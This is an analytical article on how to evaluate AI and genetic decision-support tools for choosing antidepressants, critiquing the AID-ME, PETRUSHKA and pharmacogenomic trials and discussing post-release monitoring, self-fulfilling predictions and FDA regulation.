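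Adapting to week-two scores would be faster, but that proxy could favour a sedating drug. DIAMANTE, a trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, avoided the long wait by adapting to daily step counts instead. Its algorithm used them to learn which text messages to send to encourage walking. Step counts are a reasonable outcome for a programme meant to increase walking, but if participants walk more, that doesn't necessarily mean their depression has improved.

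Patients who join later may also differ from earlier ones. If the trial starts assigning more patients to the AI as people with milder illness begin to enrol, the AI group will look better for that reason alone. To avoid this, investigators can keep the allocation fixed within blocks of time and compare patients only within each block. For most depression trials, a fixed allocation with planned checks for harm, futility and sample size is simpler and loses little.

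### What trial reports should contain

DECIDE-AI sets out what researchers should report about small, early studies in which an AI's advice affects real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific and 10 general items. The guideline treats clinicians as study participants, because their experience and reasons for rejecting advice affect the results. A comparison group is optional, since these studies are usually too small to measure benefit.

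*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the version of the algorithm, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, and how the output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the AI's errors or justify not doing so. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist, which now has 30 items.

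Martindale and colleagues found that the typical AI trial met 90% of the full CONSORT-AI checklist, counting items that didn't apply as met. But only 20% of trials met the item on the algorithm's version, and 42% met the item on access to the AI or its code. The overall score is misleading because a reader who doesn't know which version was tested can't tell whether the result applies to the version on sale. A complete report can also describe a badly designed trial, as Vasey and colleagues acknowledge.

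The protocol for a trial of a language model needs to give more than the product's name. *Agentic AI and related systems* recommends that protocols fix the versions of the model and its instructions, the data and tools the model may use, and the actions that need human approval.

### Updates during a trial

The simplest way to handle updates is to keep one version of the AI throughout the trial, except for urgent safety fixes. Developers should experiment before the trial starts. Vasey and colleagues accept changes during early studies if researchers make them safely and report them, but regard changes during a comparative trial as questionable unless they are part of the protocol. CONSORT-AI asks researchers to report any change of version and the reason for it, but it does not cover systems that learn continuously.

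A trial may be unable to keep one version of the AI fixed for two years if the supplier withdraws it. The protocol can then specify in advance who may approve an update and what tests it must pass. The trial would evaluate this process of supplying and updating advice rather than a single model. Investigators should record which version each patient's doctor used and keep randomising patients to a control group after every update, so that each version has controls from the same period.

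Even then, the trial may provide little evidence about the latest version. If 600 patients join and the AI changes after the first 400, only 100 patients per group can be used to evaluate the new version. With a standard deviation of 8, that is enough to detect only differences of about 3.2 HAM-D points or more, which is larger than the average benefit of an antidepressant over placebo.

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing trial data from patients for whom the old and new versions agree. Their design, BRIDGE, is for models that flag high-risk patients for an intervention. If the two versions flag equally many patients and their trials would be the same size, the number of new patients needed is

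N × (1 − overlap)

where N is the size of a completely new trial and overlap is the share of the new version's high-risk patients that the old version also flagged. In a simulated trial of extra breast scans, N was 20,392 and the overlap was 46.6%, so the new trial would need about 10,900 patients.

A similar approach might work for antidepressant advice when both versions recommend the same drug, but the conditions would be hard to meet. The two trials must have similar patients, treatments and outcome measures. Nercessian and colleagues also assume that doctors comply with the AI's recommendations. A new version with a clearer display could change how often doctors follow the same advice. Results from the old version would then be a poor predictor of results from the new one, even for patients who get the same recommendation from both.

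## What trials in depression have found

Two randomised trials, AID-ME and PETRUSHKA, have tested whether depressed patients do better when software built with machine learning helps choose their antidepressant. AID-ME, a small trial, reported a large gain in remission. The much larger PETRUSHKA trial reported that fewer patients stopped taking their drug. Trials of genetic testing are a useful comparison because doctors in those trials also receive advice they may ignore.

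### The AID-ME trial

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested a system made by the Montreal company Aifred Health. Patients fill in questionnaires, and the system shows the clinician their scores and the steps of a Canadian treatment guideline that fit those scores. It also shows a neural network's estimates of the chance of remission on eight antidepressants and two combinations. The network was trained on data from 9,042 patients in 21 studies.

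The investigators randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, 25 to the system and 22 to a control group. Control clinicians received the same questionnaire results as PDF files and the same training in the guideline, which made the comparison demanding, since most doctors get neither. Patients knew that the study had two groups but not how they differed, and the raters who scored the MADRS didn't know who was in which group.

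Of 74 eligible patients, 61 had a second MADRS rating and entered the analysis. Remission meant a score below 11 when the patient left the study, normally at 12 weeks.

| Outcome | With the system (42 patients) | Control (19 patients) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 12 (28.6%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Response | 17 (40.5%) | 3 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
| Average fall in MADRS score | 12.0 points | 4.9 points | 0.05 |
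| Average fall per week in the study | 1.26 points | 0.37 points | 0.03 |

Remission was the only primary outcome. Benrimoh and colleagues calculated the weekly figures by dividing each patient's improvement by the time that patient spent in the study, which makes the difference look bigger than it was. Over a full 12 weeks, falls of 12.0 and 4.9 points equal 1.0 and 0.4 points a week.

Three patients in the system group and none in the control group had serious adverse events, but the local investigators judged all three unrelated to the system. The system group had fewer adverse events overall, with 1.9 per patient compared with 2.7 in the control group.

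### No remissions among 19 patients

The result depends heavily on the zero in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues expected about 10% of control patients to remit, based on earlier studies of similar patients. If that is the true rate, the chance of seeing no remissions among 19 patients is

0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%

At a remission rate of 10%, the most likely number of remissions is one or two. Two remissions would have made the comparison 28.6% against 10.5% and raised the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.19.

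The remission rate with the system was unremarkable in itself, since about a third of depressed patients reach remission on their first treatment. However, AID-ME's patients were harder to treat than average. Most had recurrent depression, and all came from psychiatric practices because the pandemic made it hard to recruit in primary care.

The difference in average improvement, 7.1 MADRS points, is about 0.55 standard deviations. Antidepressants beat placebo by about 0.25 standard deviations. Better advice about antidepressants seems unlikely to help twice as much as the antidepressants themselves, especially when the control doctors had the same scores and guideline. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, because only an overestimate is large enough to be significant. The 95% interval for the difference in remission runs from roughly 8 to 44 percentage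 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the trial's estimate.

The trial ended early because pandemic delays had used up its money. This avoided the upward bias that comes from stopping when results look good, but it left the control group very small.

### Recruitment, missing patients and clustering

The investigators had assigned similar numbers of clinicians to each group, but 53 of the 74 patients were in the system group and 21 in the control group. Sixteen clinicians with the system recruited at least one patient, an average of 3.3 each, compared with 11 clinicians without it, who averaged 1.9. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with the new tool may have been more motivated, which could have improved the care they gave.

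Selective recruitment could also have produced groups with different chances of improving. The recorded differences don't clearly favour the system. Patients in its group started with slightly higher MADRS scores (33 compared with 30) and more of them had post-traumatic stress disorder, but fewer had an alcohol use disorder.

The analysis left out 11 of the 53 patients in the system group and two of the 21 controls because they had no second rating. If none of these 13 remitted, the remission rates become 12 of 53 (22.6%) and 0 of 21, and the p-value rises only to about 0.015.

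The primary test also treated patients as independent, although the trial had randomised their doctors. With an average of 2.3 analysed patients per recruiting doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 1.06. It would be larger if a few doctors had recruited most of the patients or if results differed greatly between doctors. Having 19 controls is a more serious problem than either the clustering or the missing patients.

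### What the AI contributed

Clinicians opened the AI's predictions at 67% of first visits, 7% of second visits and almost never after that. The drop was partly by design, because the model only predicts the outcome of an initial treatment and can't take account of a drug that has just failed. Clinicians used the guideline steps at 69% of first visits, 80% of second visits and still 47% of visits at week 12.

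The benefit, if real, could therefore have come from the guideline steps. A doctor who sees a prompt to raise the dose beside a week-four score showing little improvement may act sooner than one who has the same score in a PDF. Starting everyone on escitalopram, the model's usual first choice, might also have achieved any gain that came from the predictions. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that the trial can't separate the effects of the system's parts.

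At least 13 of the trial paper's 35 authors were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health. One of them, Benrimoh, trained the clinicians, helped run the study and its analysis, and wrote the first draft of the paper. University statisticians reviewed the analysis plan, and the raters' blinding gives some protection against bias, but the paper calls for larger trials by independent investigators.

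### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

PETRUSHKA, developed at the University of Oxford, asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid and then recommends three antidepressants. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it predicts symptoms after eight weeks:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

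The first term comes from the English primary care records of 187,757 people who took fluoxetine, and the second from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. Taking the comparison between drugs from trials is sensible because confounding by indication can't distort it there.

It also means that much of the patient information the tool uses can't affect which drug it ranks highest. The fluoxetine prediction is the same whichever drug the patient might take. A history of childhood maltreatment or diabetes changes that prediction, which moves the predicted scores for all the drugs up or down together. Only the characteristics in the trial model, such as age, sex, initial severity and certain symptoms, can change how the drugs rank.

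The tool uses one odds ratio per drug for all patients when it estimates the risk of side effects and of stopping treatment. If it gives mirtazapine a lower risk of nausea than vortioxetine for one patient, it does so for every patient, though the size of the difference can vary.

Patients' preferences can change the overall ranking a great deal. The tool gives a third of the weight to symptoms, a third to the chance of staying on the drug and a third to side effects, and the patient's answers decide how to divide the last third. With made-up scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), two drugs might compare like this:

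| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Staying on the drug | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Avoiding nausea | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total for a patient concerned only about weight gain | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Total for a patient concerned only about nausea | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The predictions are identical for both patients, but the tool would recommend B to one and A to the other. Patients see each drug's expected side effects and learn its name only after they have chosen.

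### Fewer patients stopped their drug

Andrea Cipriani, who leads the project, and colleagues published the trial's results in JAMA in March 2026. They randomised 540 adults at 47 sites, 271 to the tool and 269 to usual care, in which doctors chose a drug using their own judgment or guidelines. The trial excluded people with treatment-resistant depression.

The primary outcome was stopping the prescribed antidepressant for any reason within eight weeks. According to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), 41 of 241 patients (17%) stopped with the tool and 69 of 252 (27%) stopped with usual care. The adjusted risk was 38% lower with the tool (95% interval 12% to 56%). About one more patient in ten stayed on the drug with the tool, a useful gain from software that takes three minutes.

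Side effects accounted for more than half of the difference, leading 22 patients to stop treatment in the tool group and 39 in the usual-care group. A tool designed to avoid the side effects that patients dislike most should produce this pattern.

But patients and doctors knew who had used the tool, and their beliefs about it can influence whether a patient stops a drug. A patient who helped choose her drug may put up with a side effect such as dry mouth for longer. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the tool group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant by week eight. Switching from a poor drug can be good care, so fewer switches aren't necessarily an improvement.

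The analysis also left out more patients from the tool group (30) than from usual care (17). If all of them had stopped their drugs, the rates would be 26% and 32%, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. This assumption is harsh, because 20 of the 47 were left out as ineligible, but it leaves some doubt about the result.

### Symptoms at eight and 24 weeks

Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 with usual care, an adjusted difference of 1.92 points (95% interval 0.78 to 3.06). Anxiety scores were also lower with the tool.

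Only 129 patients in each group had a PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks, fewer than half of those randomised. The overall advantage would disappear if the missing patients in the tool group were nearly two points worse off than those in usual care, which is possible even if both groups are missing the same number of scores.

The improvement in persistence with treatment is too small to explain the difference. If taking an antidepressant lowers HAM-D scores by two points more than placebo, keeping ten more patients in every hundred on their drug would lower the average by only 0.2 points. The 1.92-point difference is on another scale, but the scales don't differ enough to account for the gap. Either the tool also led to better drug choices or better care, or something other than treatment lowered the scores.

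Patients' expectations could explain the difference in PHQ-9 scores, because patients filled in the questionnaire themselves and knew their group. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who didn't know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at either time. However, expectation alone should have lowered the tool group's scores at eight weeks too, when the consultation was fresher in patients' minds. The missing scores are a more likely source of error. The assessors should also have seen a real benefit of this size, although their result doesn't prove that the tool has no effect on symptoms.

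### Patients treated by psychiatrists

Among patients in primary care, 36 of 226 (16%) stopped in the group using the tool, compared with 66 of 234 (28%) in the usual-care group. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. Cipriani's team suggests that psychiatrists gain less from the tool because they already know a wider range of drugs. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente who wrote the accompanying editorial, suggests the same and adds that patients who see specialists may be more determined to continue treatment.

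Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence of a difference to explain. Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves 15 patients in the tool group, of whom five stopped, and 18 in usual care, of whom three stopped. The risk of stopping was twice as high with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 7 times, which includes both serious harm and the benefit found in the whole trial.

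The two settings were also in different countries, with the primary care sites in Brazil and the UK and the psychiatric patients in Canada (Gratzer, 2026). A true difference between the settings could therefore reflect the countries' health systems rather than psychiatrists' skill. The trial supports using the tool in primary care but provides almost no evidence about its use by psychiatrists.

### Better matching or different drugs

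The groups took very different drugs. Psychiatric News gives the three most common in each:

| With the tool | Usual care |
|---|---|
| Mirtazapine (29%) | Sertraline (52%) |
| Escitalopram (28%) | Citalopram (15%) |
| Vortioxetine (24%) | Fluoxetine (9%) |

Some of the benefit may have come from moving patients away from sertraline, regardless of which patients they were. For example, if every doctor prescribed escitalopram first and 20% of patients stopped taking it, that would account for seven of the ten percentage points without any personalisation. The trial had no group in which every patient received the same alternative drug, so nobody knows how much of the gain depended on matching drugs to patients.

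PETRUSHKA randomised patients rather than doctors, so doctors could have carried the tool's advice over to their control patients. The mix of drugs also suggests that they didn't do this for many of them, because usual care still relied mainly on sertraline.

Commentators disagree about what explains the improved outcomes. In the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), the developers describe an "AI-driven tool" and claim the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. In the passages Gratzer quotes from Simon's editorial, *Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers*, Simon describes research on personalised depression treatment as "decades of disappointment" and recommends using patients' preferences until biology can guide the choice, because asking about them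 costs little and causes no delay.

Simon's practical advice is reasonable, but the trial doesn't show that preferences produced the benefit. It had no group whose doctors asked about preferences without using the predictions, and it didn't test biomarkers. The tool's ranking method does give preferences a lot of influence. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani accepts that the trial can't separate the effect of better matching from the effect of involving patients in the decision. Separating them would take a much larger trial, perhaps a factorial one.

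Cipriani's team is now designing a double-blind trial to study this question. In the JAMA paper, they argued that blinding was ethically impossible because a placebo tool would make random recommendations that could harm patients. A sham tool limited to drugs suitable for the patient would largely avoid that danger. The developers also hope to add genetic and brain-imaging data to the tool. Simon's editorial gives little reason for optimism, since earlier research found no reproducible biomarkers for choosing a drug.

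### Genotype-guided prescribing

Genes affect how fast people break down selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the group of antidepressants that includes sertraline and escitalopram. Slow metabolisers can have too much of a drug in their blood, and fast ones too little. *Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression* (Blake, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, ADOPT PGx, that tested whether giving doctors this genetic information helps patients. The trial randomised 1,460 people aged eight or over who had been depressed for at least three months.

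Doctors received the advice through alerts in the electronic record, standard notes with prescribing recommendations, and consultations with pharmacists (Vanderbilt Health, 2026). The doctors were free to ignore it. The investigators stored DNA from the usual-care patients and tested it only after six months. They could then compare just the 692 patients in the two groups whose genetic results indicated a different drug or dose, so the result was not diluted by patients whose treatment the test would not have changed.

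The primary outcome was the change in score on PROMIS, a depression questionnaire, after three months. Scores fell by 4.3 points with genetic advice and 4.0 without it (p = 0.68). Side effects didn't differ significantly either. At six months, however, 153 of 317 patients (48.3%) were in remission with the advice and 122 of 310 (39.4%) without it (p = 0.02).

The late result is encouraging but hard to explain. If the advice works by improving SSRI doses, side effects should have fallen within weeks, but they didn't. Remission at six months was also a secondary outcome. If a treatment does nothing and a trial tests five independent secondary outcomes, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will have a p-value of 0.02 or less. Blake and colleagues reasonably conclude that future trials should last longer, and they don't claim to have proved a benefit.

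PETRUSHKA also found no early difference in symptoms but a later gain in patients' own ratings. Missing data are a much smaller problem in ADOPT PGx, which had six-month results for 91% of the 692 patients. But 87% of those patients were already receiving drug treatment when they joined, so the advice would have had to replace many existing prescriptions, whereas PETRUSHKA's patients were starting a new drug.

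### Earlier genetic trials

Larger and older trials don't show the same delay. PRIME Care randomised 1,944 American veterans, and a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians reports that doctors with genetic results prescribed fewer drugs that interacted with their patients' genes. Yet remission at six months did not differ significantly between the groups. U.S. Pharmacist reports that the effect on symptoms was greatest at 12 weeks, whereas in ADOPT PGx the benefit appeared only after that. Chance is a likely reason for this difference in timing.

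*Pharmacogenomics and the Management of Mood Disorders* describes a trial of the commercial GeneSight test in 1,167 patients who had responded poorly to at least one antidepressant. At eight weeks, blinded central raters found no significant difference in symptom improvement, the primary outcome, which was 27.2% with the test and 24.4% without it. More patients reached remission with the test (15.3%) than without it (10.1%).

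A five-point difference is a more believable effect of prescribing advice than the 28.6 points reported in AID-ME. A trial would need about 640 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and AID-ME analysed 61 patients in total.

Pooled results also point to a small effect. *Precision medicine decision-making under pharmacogenomics in nursing* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials, in which genetic guidance lowered HAM-D scores by an extra 0.75 points and raised the remission rate by a relative 37%. Most of the benefits shrank or lost statistical significance when the analysis included only trials with a lower risk of bias. Some negative trials may also have gone unpublished, according to the meta-analysis. The 0.75-point gain is close to the 0.9 points that AI matching might gain under generous assumptions.

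### Other studies and trials under way

In a trial described in UC Irvine's *A new era of precision depression treatment*, algorithms chose between antidepressants using brain scans, cognitive tests and psychiatric assessments. The response rate was 71.4% among patients whose biomarkers were favourable for both drugs and 42.8% among those with no favourable biomarkers. This compares different kinds of patient, and those expected to do well on either drug don't need an algorithm to choose one, so the difference is weak evidence of how well the algorithms chose.

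*Comparing Usual Care With Coordinated Clinician and Patient Use of Mobile Technology* describes a primary care pilot of information-sharing technology that didn't use AI to choose drugs. PHQ-9 scores improved in all groups, with no significant difference between them. The result is a reminder that showing doctors more data doesn't automatically help, although the study had only about 60 patients and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

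In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PRIME Care's data to build a tool for deciding when to change treatment. They studied 1,307 patients who hadn't responded by week four. These patients' chance of responding by week 12 ranged from 11.1% to 39.9%, depending on early improvement, physical health, post-traumatic stress disorder and whether genetic results were available. The tool marked 77% of them as candidates for a change. Mulsant and colleagues say it needs validation before a trial. Accurate forecasts won't be enough, as the German trial of early medication change found.

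A Canadian trial of prescribing advice based on genetic tests may provide a better model for blinding. *Pharmacogenetic-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing in Adolescents (PGx-GAP)* is the protocol for a comparison of genotype-guided with guideline-based SSRI prescribing in 452 adolescents. Patients, caregivers, prescribers and assessors are not meant to know which group a patient is in. A trial of AI advice could similarly give every doctor a recommendation in the same format, whether it came from the AI or a guideline.

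### The main trials compared

| Trial | Design | Comparator | Primary endpoint | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-ME | 47 clinicians randomised, 61 patients analysed | Same questionnaire results and guideline training | MADRS remission at study exit | 28.6% vs 0% | Only 19 controls |
| PETRUSHKA | 540 patients randomised, open-label | Usual care | Stopping the drug by 8 weeks | 17% vs 27%; no symptom difference at 8 weeks | Patients knew their group, and over half of 24-week PHQ-9 scores were missing |
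| ADOPT PGx | 1,460 patients randomised, 692 in the main analysis | Usual care, with genetic results withheld | PROMIS change at 3 months | No significant difference; remission at 6 months 48.3% vs 39.4% | The only clear benefit was in a secondary outcome |
| GeneSight trial | 1,167 patients, blinded central raters | Usual care | HAM-D improvement at 8 weeks | No significant difference; remission 15.3% vs 10.1% | Benefits appeared only in secondary outcomes |
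| PRIME Care | 1,944 veterans randomised | Usual care | Remission over 24 weeks | No significant difference at 6 months | Veterans may differ from other patients |

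## Monitoring advice after release

A trial tests one version of an AI system, but the developer may replace that version every few months, before its long-term results are known. Suppose 300 patients a month start depression treatment at a network of clinics that uses AI advice, and the developer releases a new version every four months. If nobody drops out, the results for version 1 arrive like this:

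| Months after release | Version in use | Patients advised by version 1 | With an eight-week score | With a six-month outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (retired) | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 (retired) | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

When the developer retires version 1, none of its 1,200 patients has a six-month outcome. The number of outcomes at retirement is

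patients per month × (months in use − months of follow-up)

or zero if follow-up takes longer than the version lasts.

Even with complete results, there may be too few patients to detect a serious harm. Suppose the clinics had withheld the advice from a random half of these patients, and the advice lowered six-month remission from 40% to 35%. The comparison would have only a 43% chance of detecting that drop, and the last results would arrive when doctors were already using version 3.

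### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Results from version 1 are a good guide to version 2 if the two give nearly the same advice. The developer can check this in a day by running both versions on the stored records of the same 1,200 patients. Suppose the two versions recommend different drugs for 60 of them (5%). Even if switching drugs changed the chance of remission by ten percentage points in all 60, the overall remission rate would move by only half a point.

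Those 60 patients still need a closer look. An antidepressant on its own can trigger mania, so an update that changes the advice for people with a history of mania could be dangerous even if there are few such patients. Each case should also be run several times, because a language model's answers vary. If version 1 gives a different recommendation on 4% of cases when run twice, a 5% difference between versions is mostly random variation.

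As with reusing trial data, earlier evidence may no longer apply even when the advice is identical, because doctors may follow the advice more often or the mix of patients may change.

Many products run on another company's language model, so some updates come without warning. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) suggests rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes. This would reveal a change quickly, but it would not show whether patients do better or worse on the new advice.

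### Self-fulfilling predictions

Advice also changes the data that analysts use to judge it. Suppose a clinic gives all its depressed patients a drug and therapy. Of 100 recently ill patients, 60 remit, and 60 would also remit on the drug alone. Of 100 patients with long-standing illness, 30 remit, but only 10 would remit on the drug alone.

A model trained on these records correctly predicts remission rates of 60% and 30%. The clinic is short of therapists, so it stops offering therapy to the patients with the lower predicted rate.

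| | Therapy for everyone | Therapy only for the recently ill |
|---|---|---|
| Remissions, recently ill | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Remissions, long-standing illness | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All remissions | 90 | 70 |
| Correct forecasts | 130 of 200 (65%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A forecast counts as correct here if a recently ill patient remits or a patient with long-standing illness doesn't. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of remitters who were recently ill and the share of non-remitters who had long-standing illness. Both measures improve because the clinic has made the pessimistic forecast come true for 20 more patients.

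van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their simplest case, doctors previously treated everyone and now treat only patients with a good forecast. If the treatment helps the patients who lose it, the AUC rises and the policy does harm. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and the effect didn't require large differences between patients in how much the treatment helped.

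A model's accuracy can also fall when its use helps patients. If the clinic had started with no therapy for anyone and used the model to offer it to patients with long-standing illness, remissions would have risen from 70 to 90 and the AUC would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.65. A clinic that withdraws models when their accuracy drops would stop this helpful use and continue the harmful one.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, gives a better warning. In the harmful case, the model predicts 30% remission for long-standing illness and the clinic observes 10%. But many developers would respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would predict 10% and look perfectly calibrated, while patients with long-standing illness would still get no therapy.

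Good calibration isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated in use has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof assumes a single yes-or-no characteristic and the same mix of patients before and after release, so real cases will be less clear-cut. They recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead of accuracy. Here, that monitoring would have shown the clinic that the share of long-standing patients in therapy had fallen from 100% to zero. To learn whether such a change helps, they prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers have the model, because outcomes can also change over time for other reasons.

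### What to record

Later analysts can evaluate advice only if the system stores the right information when the doctor makes the decision.

| Record | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| Exact version, including the model's instructions, reference documents and safety filters | A change in any of these can alter the advice |
| The patient information available to the AI | Developers can run a new version on the same cases |
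| The advice as the doctor saw it, and when | Advice that arrives after the prescription can't have influenced it |
| The doctor's choice before and after seeing the advice | The difference shows which decisions changed |
| The probability of each option | Importance weights depend on it |
| Symptom scores on fixed dates, with reasons for any that are missing | Patients who seek appointments may be sicker than the rest |

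The software can log only its own probabilities, so analysts still have to estimate the doctor's. Asking for the doctor's initial choice takes time, so a clinic could do it for a random tenth of patients.

Fixed dates matter because the average score can improve simply when different patients report. For example, an update that reminds everyone to fill in the questionnaire could bring in more scores from patients who have recovered.

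Privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing full histories. Lee and colleagues propose labelling each shared record with a category, to separate patients whose evaluation weights differ. In 24 tests on online recommendation data, using 64 categories narrowed the range of possible answers by a median of 93%. But the hospital has to know which policies analysts will want to compare, which is difficult if a new version appears every four months.

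### Randomising between equally good options

Advice that doctors nearly always follow can become impossible to evaluate. Suppose an AI recommends escitalopram for a certain kind of patient and doctors follow it 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such patients, only 50 get another drug, usually for a specific reason, so the records can't show whether sertraline would have worked better.

The software could prevent this by choosing at random when two drugs look equally good for a patient. It would log a probability of 0.5 for each, and the doctor and patient could still refuse the choice. If 120 of the network's 300 new patients each month have such a tie, the software will assign about 720 a year to each option. If all the ties are between the same two drugs and patients take the drug assigned, one year of data would estimate the difference in remission rates to within about five percentage points,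 and four years of data to within about 2.5.

The developer would release about 12 versions in those four years, but the evidence would still accumulate because it compares drugs rather than versions. A new version may produce ties for different patients, but each comparison remains fair because the drugs are assigned at random.

The ethical argument for letting the software choose between tied drugs is that patients lose little. Doctors already choose between similar drugs partly by habit. If the software treats two drugs as tied only when their forecast chances of remission are within two percentage points, and the forecasts are right, a patient should expect to lose at most two points in the chance of remission. But two drugs may look equal only because the AI's data omit a past overdose, so the doctor should confirm that both are acceptable before the software chooses.

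Two drugs with equal chances of remission can have very different side effects, as with mirtazapine and bupropion in Kleinerman and colleagues' prototype, so one may be better for the patient than the other. Patients should be able to rule out a drug because of its side effects.

Patients should also know that their drug may be chosen at random. American research rules allow ethics boards to waive consent for some minimal-risk studies, but a clinic can easily explain the procedure at the first visit and let patients opt out. Hiding it would be hard to justify when patients believe that the software is choosing for them personally. Telling them may reduce the hope that personalised advice creates, but it should do so equally for patients on either drug.

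### Checking results before they are complete

Clinics want to catch a harmful update early, so analysts check the results repeatedly. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Using a 0.5% threshold at each check keeps that chance below 5% but makes real harm harder to detect.

Bad outcomes may also be recorded before good ones. Suppose 300 patients start treatment in a new version's first month, and 30 soon stop because of side effects. The clinic records these as failures at once but doesn't score the other 270 until week eight. After a month, every recorded outcome is a failure, even if the new version is excellent.

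Analysts can avoid this by including only patients who started at least eight weeks ago and accounting for those with missing scores. They should compare these patients with randomised controls who started in the same weeks. Serious events such as suicide attempts shouldn't wait for this analysis, because a clinician can review each one immediately.

Because outcomes take six months, 1,800 of the network's patients are always partway through follow-up. Suppose one version stays in use for ten months, with half the patients randomised to go without its advice. By then, 600 patients in each group have outcomes, and remission is 34% with the advice and 40% without it. A cautious clinic might pause the advice at this point, but another 900 patients in each group have started treatment and don't yet have outcomes. If 40% of them remit in both groups, the final gap will be only 2.4 points, which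 could easily be chance. The monitoring plan should therefore allow a pause on early evidence and require a second analysis when the remaining outcomes are in.

### What regulators require

American rules may require no outcome evidence for advice to doctors. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which kinds qualify. An important consideration is whether the doctor can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. Excluded software doesn't have to meet the agency's requirements before or after release, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A tool that shows doctors several antidepressants and explains its reasoning might qualify.

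Software that advises patients can count as a medical device. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and mentions no study of patient outcomes after release. The agency relied on usability studies, software documentation and similarity to an older insulin program.

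The FDA also agreed in advance to certain updates, provided that the core dosing logic stays the same and the software passes every test. This makes it more reasonable to apply evidence about doses from one version to the next. But the permitted updates include new languages and new ways of entering data, which could change how well patients follow the instructions.

The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health by November 2025, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At that meeting, advisers discussed a hypothetical language-model therapist for adults with major depression. Their non-binding advice, summarised in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), was that monitoring should mirror the evidence collected before release and might include engagement, adherence and symptom reports. Symptom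 reports would be the most useful of these.

Speakers disagreed about whether monitoring could work. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate a system that changes constantly. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, wanted developers to evaluate their own systems continuously while the FDA audits the process. Jacobson's plan is more practical, but an audit won't find harm that the developer doesn't measure.

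In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible forms of monitoring: repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sample outputs, and checks for declining performance. None of these necessarily measures whether patients recover. Clinician review has the same limitation as Utah's agreement thresholds, and a self-fulfilling prediction can score well on performance checks.

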